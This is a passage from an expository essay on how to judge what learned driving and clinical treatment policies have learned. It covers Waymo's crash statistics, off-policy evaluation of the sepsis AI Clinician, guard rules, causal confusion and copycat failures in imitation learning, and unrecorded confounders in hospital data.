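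Waymo has driven almost that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists fatal crashes in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and notes that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these too. The first two crashes happened before the end of June 2026 and killed one person each. With two deaths, the same test requires about 578 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

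The number of clean miles needed also depends on the human rate chosen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, and at the upper figure 214 million clean miles would be enough. The rate is higher on city streets. In the human data that Teoh and colleagues used, drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

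Someone who trusts testing can reply that we don't need to wait for data on deaths, because serious injuries are more common and a fall from 58 crashes to three is far too large to be luck. This argument is strong if fatal crashes are mostly more severe versions of the crashes that injure people. That might not be true of a learned policy, which could handle ordinary dangers better than people do but fail badly in some rare situation. The crash record contains no evidence of such a fault in Waymo's cars, but it cannot rule one out.

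### When the policy changes

Miles already driven are evidence about the software that drove them. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, though recent releases account for a larger share. It defends this by citing studies of automatic braking that pool several manufacturers, and notes that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. Pooling makes sense for measuring the effect of Waymo's service as a whole, but the pooled miles are much weaker evidence about a policy retrained last month.

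Suppose the mileage count restarted with each retraining. Infobae reports that Waymo's total grew by 50 million miles between its last two safety reports. Human drivers would have about ten crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, so four or fewer would be good evidence that the new version was safer than human drivers. But a fleet no safer than the national human rate would have a 58% chance of recording no deaths, so a developer who retrained the policy every 50 million miles could never show from road deaths alone that the current version was less deadly than people.

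Miles driven by an earlier version of the software are evidence about a new version only to the extent that the two behave alike. An engineer who corrects one hand-written rule can often say which situations the change affects, but retraining a network can alter all its weights and change its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to affect. The developer can replay old situations in simulation and compare the two versions, but they might agree in every replay and differ elsewhere. For new releases, Waymo relies on a separate approval process and a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that software fixes have not always solved the problems they were meant to fix.

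Monitoring can catch some problems before they cause a crash. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix, according to the Arizona newspaper report *Data*. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, finds that the European Union's approval scheme for automated driving tests how the whole system behaves, not how its parts work, and continues to monitor the cars after they go on sale. Eriksson objects that this makes the public the subjects of an experiment that never ends.

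### Trials and old records in medicine

Medicine's strongest test is the randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign some patients to care guided by the policy and others to usual care, then compare outcomes. Randomisation balances the groups, on average, even for influences that nobody recorded, so researchers can credit a difference in survival to the policy without knowing how it works. But trials have to be large. To detect a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group. As with a retrained car, retraining the policy would also raise the question of whether the old evidence still applies.

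Because trials are slow and expensive, researchers often turn to *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records made while clinicians followed their own. The classic method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)}{\pi_{\text{clin}}(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)}$$

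$Y_i$ is patient $i$'s outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death, and $n$ is the number of patients. The *importance weight* $w_i$ is the new policy's probability of giving the treatment that the patient received, divided by the clinicians' probability of giving it. Suppose clinicians gave a drug to 20% of similar patients and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient then has a weight of 5, to stand in for the untreated ones, who have a weight of 0.

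When there are several decisions, the ratios multiply, so a single disagreement can reduce a patient's weight to zero. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients remain usable if, at each step, the new policy always picks one treatment and clinicians chose the same one with a fixed probability.

| Chance that clinicians agree at each decision | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
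|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 774 | 599 | 358 |
| 80% | 800 | 328 | 107 | 12 |
| 50% | 500 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

If 25 of the 31 patients in the bottom row survived, the estimated survival rate would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 91%. That interval is too wide to tell whether the new policy improves on a current survival rate of 80%. Uneven weights can also make the estimate imprecise, even when many patients remain. If 99 patients have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the estimate is about as reliable as one from four equally weighted patients.

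The method also requires researchers to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, and it assumes there are no unobserved confounders. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, notes that no statistical test can confirm this assumption, but that a readable model of clinicians' choices can help people judge whether it is plausible. Matsson also uses such a model to build new policies that choose only among treatments clinicians commonly gave to similar patients, so that enough records remain to evaluate the policies. Interpretability improves the testing here, which weakens the idea that one has to choose between them.

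When a policy closely imitates clinicians, the estimate can use most of the patients because their weights stay near 1. But it mostly repeats the results the clinicians already achieved. It would do little to distinguish the antibiotics policy that responds to fever from the one that repeats yesterday's prescription, because the two agree at most recorded steps.

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence concerns the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions, using reinforcement learning rather than imitation and rewarding survival. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They tested it on records of about 79,000 more admissions from other hospitals. They estimated that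 it would do better than clinicians, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

The second finding is weak evidence on its own, since patients who received the recommended doses may have been less ill to begin with. The first depends on importance weights. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions, and even if doctors and the AI Clinician agreed 80% of the time at each one, only about 18 patients in 1,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout. Omer Gottesman and colleagues, who used sepsis as their example, warned in 2018 about estimates that depend on so few patients and about missing information. Doctors give more vasopressors to sicker patients, who die more often, so a record that doesn't fully capture how sick they were can make the drug look harmful. Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined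 the doses that the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients, which the average estimate doesn't show, and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment at all.

### Hard limits around the policy

A third view is that the policy's inner workings matter less if something else prevents its worst actions. A *guard rule* is a fixed check between the policy and the world:

$$a = \begin{cases} \pi(o) & \text{if } \pi(o) \in S(o) \\ b(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

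$S(o)$ is the set of actions that the rule permits in situation $o$, and $b(o)$ is a fallback. For a drug, $S(o)$ might contain every dose up to a maximum, with the maximum itself as the fallback. For a car, it might contain every trajectory that leaves room to stop. At speed $v$, with a delay of $\tau$ seconds before the brakes act and a deceleration of $d$, the car needs

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

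metres. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that comes to about 19 metres.

Guard rules are attractive because engineers can inspect them without understanding the network. A working dose ceiling still holds after the policy is retrained, whereas a crash record applies only to the version that produced it. Such limits are already common around learned policies. Hand-written rules controlled the cutting current in the rabbit appendectomies, and a backup system stopped the car in Kenny and colleagues' test with a cyclist. Designers can also build limits into training. In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and found that the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than human clinicians in three of the four. They then retrained it with a reward that further discouraged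 hazardous decisions.

However, a limit covers only harms that somebody foresaw. A dose ceiling prevents an overdose but does not help a patient who needs antibiotics that the policy withholds. A seven-day limit would end a course that the repeating policy had wrongly prolonged, but someone would first have to suspect that the policy might prolong it. A collision check also needs the locations of obstacles. If it uses the same detections as the policy, neither can respond to a pedestrian whom the cameras miss.

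The fallback can also be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways but entered one near the Golden Gate Bridge because of a routing error. It could not continue, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. An SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A limit on where a car may drive is sensible, but stopping is a poor fallback on a freeway. In medicine, withholding a drug can be an equally bad default.

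A guard can also hide a faulty policy. Suppose a policy plans a dangerous manoeuvre once every 10,000 miles and the guard blocks 99% of them. The public sees one failure per million miles. If the company then expands to a city where poor lane markings reduce the guard's success to 90%, failures become ten times as common, although the policy has not changed. Developers can reduce this risk by logging every intervention and treating each blocked manoeuvre as a fault in the policy. They could use the log to find out how often and where the policy goes wrong, but they would still have to work out what in the scene led it to plan the manoeuvre.

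## Does matching human drivers show what a driving policy has learned?

Suppose a recording of a drive contains 10,000 frames, and the driver changes action in 200 of them, for example by braking for a red light or pulling away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action matches the driver in the other 9,800 frames, so its demonstration accuracy is 98%. The 200 frames it gets wrong are the ones in which the driver responded to something. Once the policy controls the car, it repeats its own last action, so from a standstill it never pulls away.

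Another policy bases its choices on the road and is right in 95% of frames, whether or not the driver changed action. It gets 190 of the 200 changes right, but a developer who selected policies by demonstration accuracy would reject it for the copying policy, which cannot start the car. Balanced accuracy might not help, because the copying policy can do equally well on braking frames and throttle frames. A separate score for the 200 frames would reveal the copying, but only a developer who already suspected it would think to compute that score.

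Recorded driving is similarly lopsided, with little change in the controls between most frames. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the steering and acceleration commands changed from one frame to the next in CARLA100, a dataset of 100 hours of simulated driving. With both commands on a scale from −1 to 1, the squared change was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames and at least 0.1 in only 9.0%.

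### An effect mistaken for a cause

The copying policy is a case of causal confusion, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network can match the driver by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the network does not brake until the light comes on. The second network has to rely on something else that predicts braking, such as a pedestrian ahead.

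Held-out recordings cannot reveal the mistake, because the indicator accompanies braking there too. The difference appears only if someone interferes:

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{indicator on}) \approx 1, \qquad p(\text{brake} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{indicator on})) = p(\text{brake})$$

The left-hand side describes the recordings. The *do* on the right-hand side means that someone switches the indicator on by hand, which doesn't affect how often the driver brakes. Behavioural cloning estimates the left-hand quantity, but a policy needs the right-hand one when its own actions change its later inputs.

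Giving a policy more input can make it drive worse, because each added input may reveal what the expert was already doing. Experts mostly keep doing the same thing, so this information predicts their next action very well. It stops being useful when the policy takes over, because it then reflects the policy's own behaviour.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. One version of each task included the policy's previous action in its input, shown in the Atari games as a number in the corner of the screen, and the other left it out. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network design, and all the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Yet the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform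 as well as the others or never did. In Pong, including the previous action improved the policy's predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered its game score.

The researchers had planted the misleading feature in those tasks, so they looked for more natural evidence in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues. That experiment, set in the video game GTA V, compared two networks that differed only in whether they received the car's past path.

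| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction error (perplexity; lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network that was better at predicting human drivers' actions drove about half as far. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. Causal confusion would certainly be expected to produce this result, but the collision counts vary widely, and the comparison does not show what information the network used from the past path.

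Their remedy is to find the true causes by intervention. If the observation consists of $n$ features, each either influences the expert or does not, so there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. A single network can learn a policy for every set:

$$\pi_G(o) = f(o \odot G,\; G)$$

$G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, and $o \odot G$ is the observation with the features marked zero blanked out. During training $G$ changes at random, so the network learns to act on whichever features remain. The demonstrations alone cannot determine which $G$ is right, so the researchers either run the policies given by different $G$ and compare total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. For Pong they use 30 features, which gives over a billion sets, so they estimate each feature's contribution separately instead of trying every combination.

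Running the policies for a few tens of episodes closed most of the gap on the hill and hopping tasks. This method also worked in Pong and one other Atari game and helped in the third, while asking the expert did not work in any of the games. The method requires features that each describe one thing, and performance fell when the researchers mixed the hill task's features together. They had not tried the method on realistic driving, where someone would first have to turn camera images into separate features.

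The method also produces a useful list of the features the policy may use. In Pong, the researchers varied only the features the method had rejected and redrew the screen. The number in the corner changed, but the ball and paddles did not move, as one would hope.

### The stop sign, the standstill and the copycat

Engineers at Waymo had already encountered this problem. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous human driving. Its input was a simplified view from above that included a trail of the car's past positions. When an expert approaches a stop sign, the trail shows the car slowing down. A network can therefore learn to treat that slowing as its only cue to stop, and such a network never stops for the sign when it drives itself.

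They erased the trail in half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so that the network had to rely on other cues. The finished model, which included several other changes, handled stop signs and traffic lights in a real car. Hiding past information does not always help, though. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, a similar technique improved results on the hill and hopping tasks but on only one of the three Atari games. When Chuang and colleagues hid past camera frames at random, the policy completed an average of 35.6 of 100 episodes in CARLA's dense traffic, compared with 34.1 without the technique.

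A policy can also fail in this way without any record of the past. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that receives a single camera image, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left". In the demonstrations, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. It then stops too often and has difficulty starting again, which the paper calls the *inertia problem*.

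Removing the speed input is not a good fix because, although the network can use it as a shortcut, a driver also needs to know the current speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive, which encourages it to learn visual cues such as free road and traffic lights.

They found two other limits on what a developer can infer from the data. Training on more demonstrations sometimes made performance in unfamiliar environments worse, because the extra hours mostly added ordinary driving. Policies trained on the same data also differed considerably in how well they drove, depending on the random starting weights or the order of the examples, so even a developer who knew every recording could not predict which policy training would produce.

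*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) later defined an inertia failure as a drive in which the car has almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before time runs out. Its method compresses the scene into 128 features and keeps those whose past values help predict the car's speed, leaving two. The paper reports over 75% less inertia and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. This selection rule is a weaker test than an intervention, because a brake indicator could also pass it by coming on before the car has slowed much.

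Wen, Lin and colleagues named the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They proposed that a policy will copy the expert's previous action when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two camera frames are often enough to infer it, since they show how far the car has moved.

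The test for copying used a small network trained to predict each action from the previous nine, for both experts and their clones on six simulated robots. The clones' actions were more predictable than the experts' on all six, and on the hopping robot the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of that for the expert. The more repetitive a clone was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. Some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

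In CARLA, Chuang and colleagues found that past frames could both help and harm the same policy. They withheld the car's speed, so a policy given one image could not tell how fast anything was moving, and it completed only 13.1 of 100 episodes in dense traffic. With six earlier frames it completed 34.1, but in many of the remaining failures the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. The researchers then added a separate branch trained to predict only the *change* in the expert's action from the past frames, so that recovering the previous action would not help its prediction. The policy with this branch completed 52.0 episodes.

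### Drift into unfamiliar situations

A policy can respond to the right cues and still fail. It may steer by the lane markings, as its expert did, but make small errors that add up until the car drifts to the kerb, and no demonstration shows how to recover from there.

The bound that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 can be too loose to rule out even the worst case. If each of the $T$ decisions has a loss between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is still the error rate in situations that the expert visited. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the policy matches the expert 99.9% of the time in those situations, but the bound is 1,000, which is the loss from getting every decision wrong. The policy's actual performance depends on what happens after a mistake. If mistakes are equally likely at every step,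 a policy that never recovers from its first mistake will get an average of about 368 decisions wrong, compared with an average of one for a policy that always recovers immediately.

*DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", changes where the training examples come from. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. The developer trains a policy on demonstrations, lets it drive, and asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. Those answers join the dataset, the developer retrains the policy, and the cycle repeats. The policy's mistakes now produce the examples it lacked. Its excess cost is then roughly at most

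$$u\,T\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the *policy* visits, and $u$ is the most that one mistake would cost if the expert took over afterwards. If an expert can always put a mistake right at a cost of 5, the excess cost in the same example is about 5, not 1,000.

DAgger takes up an expert's time and requires letting an unfinished policy drive. Chuang and colleagues allowed it 150,000 queries in the CARLA simulator, where the expert is a program and crashes do no harm. It raised the number of completed episodes from 34.1 to 42.7 in dense traffic, but only from 67.1 to 69.7 in lighter traffic. Bansal and colleagues avoided asking experts by creating the drift artificially. They shifted the car in recorded drives by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and computed a smooth path back. They also penalised predicted paths that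 overlapped with other road users.

Drift and causal confusion are easy to mistake for each other because both produce good held-out scores and bad driving. The car at the traffic light shows the difference. The demonstrations include many examples of a light turning green, yet the copying policy still fails there because it responds to its past path rather than the light. Practice at getting back from the kerb would not correct this, and hiding the past path from a drifting policy would still leave it untrained in what to do at the kerb.

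Causal confusion and drift can make each other worse. A policy that copies its previous action may still be standing ten seconds after the light turns green, which an expert would rarely do, so the policy is also in an unfamiliar situation. De Haan and colleagues argue that causal confusion often causes failures that researchers attribute to drift. DAgger can also incidentally correct some causal confusion, because if an expert keeps answering "go" for a car standing at a green light, standing still no longer predicts staying still.

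### How much a car's own motion predicts

Driving researchers use *ego status* to mean the car's own speed, acceleration and similar readings. These readings predict very well how a driver will move over the next few seconds. A car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres in three seconds. If the driver accelerates gently, at half a metre per second squared, a policy that assumes constant speed will misplace the car by only 2.25 metres after those three seconds, without using any information about the road.

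Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether a system needs only ego status to do well in open-loop tests of end-to-end driving. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) summarises their finding that a simple network using ego status could beat much more elaborate systems. A high open-loop score is therefore poor evidence that a system uses its cameras well, let alone understands what they show.

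Zhou and colleagues built a closed-loop test from Waymo's public driving data in which a car's past would no longer predict its future. They kept the first second of each recorded scene and assigned new destinations, which required the car to turn, change lanes or go straight where the human driver might have done something else. This expanded 3,888 scenes to about 9,096, counting those with the original destinations. They tested a planner trained only by imitation and a hybrid that added reinforcement learning.

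| Scenes and planner | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, imitation only | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Original, hybrid | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Expanded, imitation only | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Expanded, hybrid | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The researchers helped the imitation planner in the expanded scenes by using whichever of its six proposed paths ended nearest the destination. When they instead used its most probable path, as they had in the original scenes, it reached only 20.6% of destinations. The planner does not receive the destination as an input, which may partly explain its failures, so the fall from 51.0% to 20.6% does not prove that it was copying.

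The collision figures also need care, because the simulation did not reproduce how the surrounding drivers had behaved. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' recorded movements while the other cars followed a simple car-following rule, the "human" car collided in 17.6% of the original scenes. Comparing the two planners is more informative than looking at either rate alone. The comparison does not support the paper's claim that adding reinforcement learning makes the policy safer. The hybrid rarely got stuck, but it collided and left the road more often than the other planner in both sets of scenes.

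Another recent approach records what the expert looked at. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes while they played Atari games for 1,160 minutes and drove in CARLA for 71 minutes. Their method, *GABRIL*, trains the network to match the expert's actions and to be most active in the parts of the image where the expert was looking. It assumes that irrelevant features do not attract the expert's gaze, which the researchers admit is not always true. The trained policy needs no eye tracking.

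Across 15 games, the average gain over ordinary behavioural cloning was 13.0%. When the researchers added the number showing the previous action, the gain rose to 27.1%, as expected if gaze steers the network away from misleading features. In CARLA, the driving score improved by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on unseen ones. The CARLA evidence is weaker because the team chose ten driving tasks for their potential to cause confusion and trained only one network per method, and Codevilla and colleagues had shown that results can vary considerably between training runs.

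Gaze shows where an expert looked but not how the expert used the past, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that their method does not address the copycat problem. They also present maps of the network's activity as explanations, including one that highlights an approaching bicycle at a junction. Training pushed these maps to resemble human gaze, so a sensible-looking map does not show that the bicycle affected the decision. Showing that would require removing the bicycle from the image and checking whether the car still gave way.

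### Can closed-loop testing replace an explanation?

A good argument for testing is that closed-loop driving can expose failures without anyone interpreting the network. It exposed the cars that would not restart, cars that failed to stop behind another vehicle, and a version of ChauffeurNet that got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. Some repairs also work without a diagnosis of the failure. DAgger requires only the right action, and one version of the remedy by de Haan and colleagues runs the candidate policies and selects the causes by total reward.

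When a car stays stopped at a green light, its behavior alone does not show why. The policy may be copying its last action or treating low speed as a reason not to accelerate. It may have missed the light, or it may have learned to go only when the car ahead goes. These faults need different fixes, and a fix aimed only at the visible symptom can cause a new one. Samsami and colleagues warn that a method can reduce this inertia simply by making the car go faster, which leads to more collisions. The hybrid planner in the Waymo scenes shows the same pattern. It got stuck in 0.5% of the original scenes instead of 32.7%, but its collision rate more than doubled.

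Chuang and colleagues changed the policy's input to find out why their own cars stayed stationary. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one. The road ahead looked the same, but the car now appeared to have been standing still. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, even though nothing in the scene required it, compared with 16.18% with their method. Identical frames are a little unnatural, which may explain some of the switches. Even so, the experiment identifies apparent standstill as a cause, which observing failed drives alone could not have done.

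They also measured how well a small separate network could recover the previous action from the policy network's internal signals. The recovery error was 0.0483 for the ordinary policy and almost the same, 0.0504, for a policy trained with a rival method that gives extra weight to moments when the expert's action changes. Yet in the frame-swapping experiment, the rival policy switched to stopping only 22.96% of the time, little more than half as often as the ordinary policy. A network can contain information about its last action without relying on it much, so detecting information inside a network can give a misleading picture of what the network uses.

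Swapping the frames is itself a test that treats the network as a black box, so the defender of testing is right on that point. The swap differs from ordinary closed-loop testing because the researchers had a particular cause in mind and changed that input while holding the current scene fixed.

When a policy drives well, the cause can be just as uncertain. Kieto studied how the coverage of demonstrations affects a policy, and replaced haphazard recordings with a program that worked out the possible turns near each starting point, ran the simulator's autopilot, and kept a recording only after checking which turn the car had made. This produced 448 recordings, about 3.3 hours of driving in two small towns. The held-out moments came from the same recordings, so the offline scores don't measure driving on new routes. In Kieto's own unlogged runs, however, the policy also drove in a town it had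 never seen. It sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, even though its demonstrations had started at most a quarter of a metre and three degrees off course.

The policy may match human drivers because it learned to recognize the road, or because it mostly follows lane points supplied by the simulator. These points were among the policy's inputs and came from the simulator's exact map, and the simulator also drew such points into the camera images during training. Kieto acknowledges both possibilities and proposes removing the points to find out, but nobody has run that experiment yet. On the simulator's roads, the policy would drive much the same way under either explanation. If roadworks moved the lanes and nobody updated the map, a policy that recognizes the road would follow the new lanes, while one that follows the points would drive into the roadworks.

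## Does matching clinicians show what a treatment policy has learned?

A policy's agreement with clinicians can mislead in four ways about what it has learned. First, a hospital database holds only what somebody measured, ordered or typed in, so it reflects the hospital's routines as well as its patients' conditions. Second, clinicians act on things that nobody records, whereas a car's cameras capture most of what its driver could see. Third, some databases leave out the clinicians' actions, so researchers have to infer them. Fourth, the "expert" is usually many clinicians, who treat similar patients differently and sometimes make mistakes.

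### Copying the laboratory order

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and clinicians often test for it when they suspect a patient is getting worse. Suppose a hospital's records cover 1,000 patient-hours. Clinicians gave a drug to raise blood pressure in 100 of those hours. They ordered a lactate test in 110 hours, including 95 of the 100 treated ones. A policy could learn the rule "treat when lactate was ordered" and ignore the result. It would agree with the clinicians in 95 of the treated hours and 885 of the untreated ones, or 98% of the time.

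Suppose the hospital starts testing every patient in one hour out of six, regardless of condition, while patients still need the drug in the same 100 hours.

| | Tests ordered on suspicion | Routine tests, one hour in six |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in which the policy treats | 110 | 167 |
| Hours treated unnecessarily | 15 | 150 |
| Hours in which it withholds a needed drug | 5 | 83 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 98% | 77% |
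| Balanced accuracy | 97% | 50% |

Treatment is unnecessary in nine of every ten hours in which the policy now gives it, and a policy that never gave the drug would agree with clinicians more often, 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy can detect policies that always predict "no change", but it did not reveal this problem beforehand. The order was a good signal only because a clinician had already examined the patient and become worried. A policy like this would be least useful for patients nobody had worried about yet, for whom a busy ward might most want a second opinion.

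Real records contain similar signals. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with whether the patient survived, whatever the result. Sicker patients also have more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics. Patients in class 4 of a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthier patients in class 1. Researchers who keep only patients with plentiful data therefore tend to train on sicker people. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists both patterns among the biases in its own data: doctors test more often as disease worsens, and they often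 order a test because they already suspect something.

A policy meant only to describe a hospital's current practice can reasonably use the order, since it is evidence that somebody is worried. Using it becomes a mistake when people rely on the policy to choose treatments and assume that it has assessed the patient.

The best-known example of routine care distorting medical records is the pneumonia case, in which asthma looked protective because patients with asthma received prompt intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues described it in 2015, looking back on a project from the 1990s in which a set of readable rules had revealed the pattern. The team decided against using a neural network partly because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody would find.

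That case involved predicting deaths, so it does not transfer directly to imitation. A policy cloned from those hospitals would have learned to send asthmatic patients to intensive care, which was the right decision. A policy that allocated care by predicted risk would have been dangerous because it would have given asthmatic patients less care. A cloned policy's typical fault is the one in the lactate example, where it takes the right action based on a signal that later stops accompanying the need for treatment.

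### What clinicians knew and nobody recorded

Experienced clinicians form an overall impression of a patient that they may never write down. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites this impression as an example of an unrecorded influence that can bias a policy's recommendations. The paper notes that reinforcement learning from clinical records assumes no unmeasured confounding, and calls this assumption "rarely true".

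Treatment can depend as much on a patient's wishes as on the patient's condition. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors may reduce vasopressors even though lactate is high. A policy trained on the lactate and dose, but not on the decision to stop prolonging life, could learn that patients with high lactate need less support. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tests for this error in MIMIC-III, using data without labels for the goal of care.

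One study compared two policies that recommend fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The first, MedDT, learned by behavioural cloning and received the clinicians' previous doses as an input. The second was trained with a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning and did not receive previous doses. MedDT imitated the clinicians much more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. It also scored slightly higher in an off-policy evaluation.

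The researchers then replaced the lactate values of test-set patients with 15 fixed levels, from very low to very high, and left everything else unchanged. Treatment guidelines recommend more support as lactate rises. The second policy's doses rose by about 10% across the range. MedDT's doses fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the extremes. MedDT was the better imitator, but its response to lactate was more worrying, and this did not show in either of its standard scores.

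The cause of the fall is less certain. Ren and Liao attribute it to comfort care, but they had no labels to check this. With data that identify patients who moved to comfort care, they could retrain the policy without those patients and see whether it then responds to rising lactate with more treatment. Their measure also combines fluids and vasopressors into a single number, so it does not establish the paper's claim that MedDT reduced vasopressors in particular. A patient whose lactate rises sharply while blood pressure and previous doses stay the same may be unlike anyone in the training data. The two policies also differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether hiding previous doses caused the difference between their results.

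### When imitation can still work

A policy can sometimes achieve the expert's results without seeing everything the expert saw. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when this is possible.

Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. A small medical diagram has four parts: the recorded chart $Z$, the clinician's unrecorded impression $L$, the treatment $X$ and the outcome $Y$. Arrows run from the chart and the impression to the treatment, because the clinician uses both. Arrows also run to the outcome from the treatment, the chart and the impression. The last of these arrows is there because the impression picks up something about the patient's condition that affects recovery and is missing from the chart. (Strictly, that condition influences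 both the impression and the outcome, but the simpler diagram gives the same answer.)

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *imitable* if the demonstrations determine a policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert in every world that fits the diagram. The outcomes themselves need not be in the data. For a single decision, the expert's performance is imitable if and only if some set of recorded variables $Z$, available to the policy before it acts, satisfies

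$$(Y \perp X \mid Z) \ \text{ in } \ G_{\underline{X}}$$

$G_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram with every arrow *out of* the treatment removed. Any remaining connection between treatment and outcome must then come from shared causes. The symbol $\perp$ means that, once $Z$ is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. If the condition holds, the policy can simply copy how often the expert chose each treatment for each value of $Z$:

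$$\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$$

The medical diagram fails the test because the unrecorded impression still connects treatment and outcome. Suppose that half of the patients with identical charts need a drug. Clinicians can tell which half by looking at them, so they treat exactly those patients, and everyone does well. A clone that sees only the charts can do no better than give the drug to a random half. It matches the clinicians' treatment rate exactly but makes the right decision for only half of the patients. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem in driving, where drone footage of a motorway does not show the tail lights that drivers respond to. In their simplest model, the drivers' average reward is 1 and a perfect clone's is 0.5.

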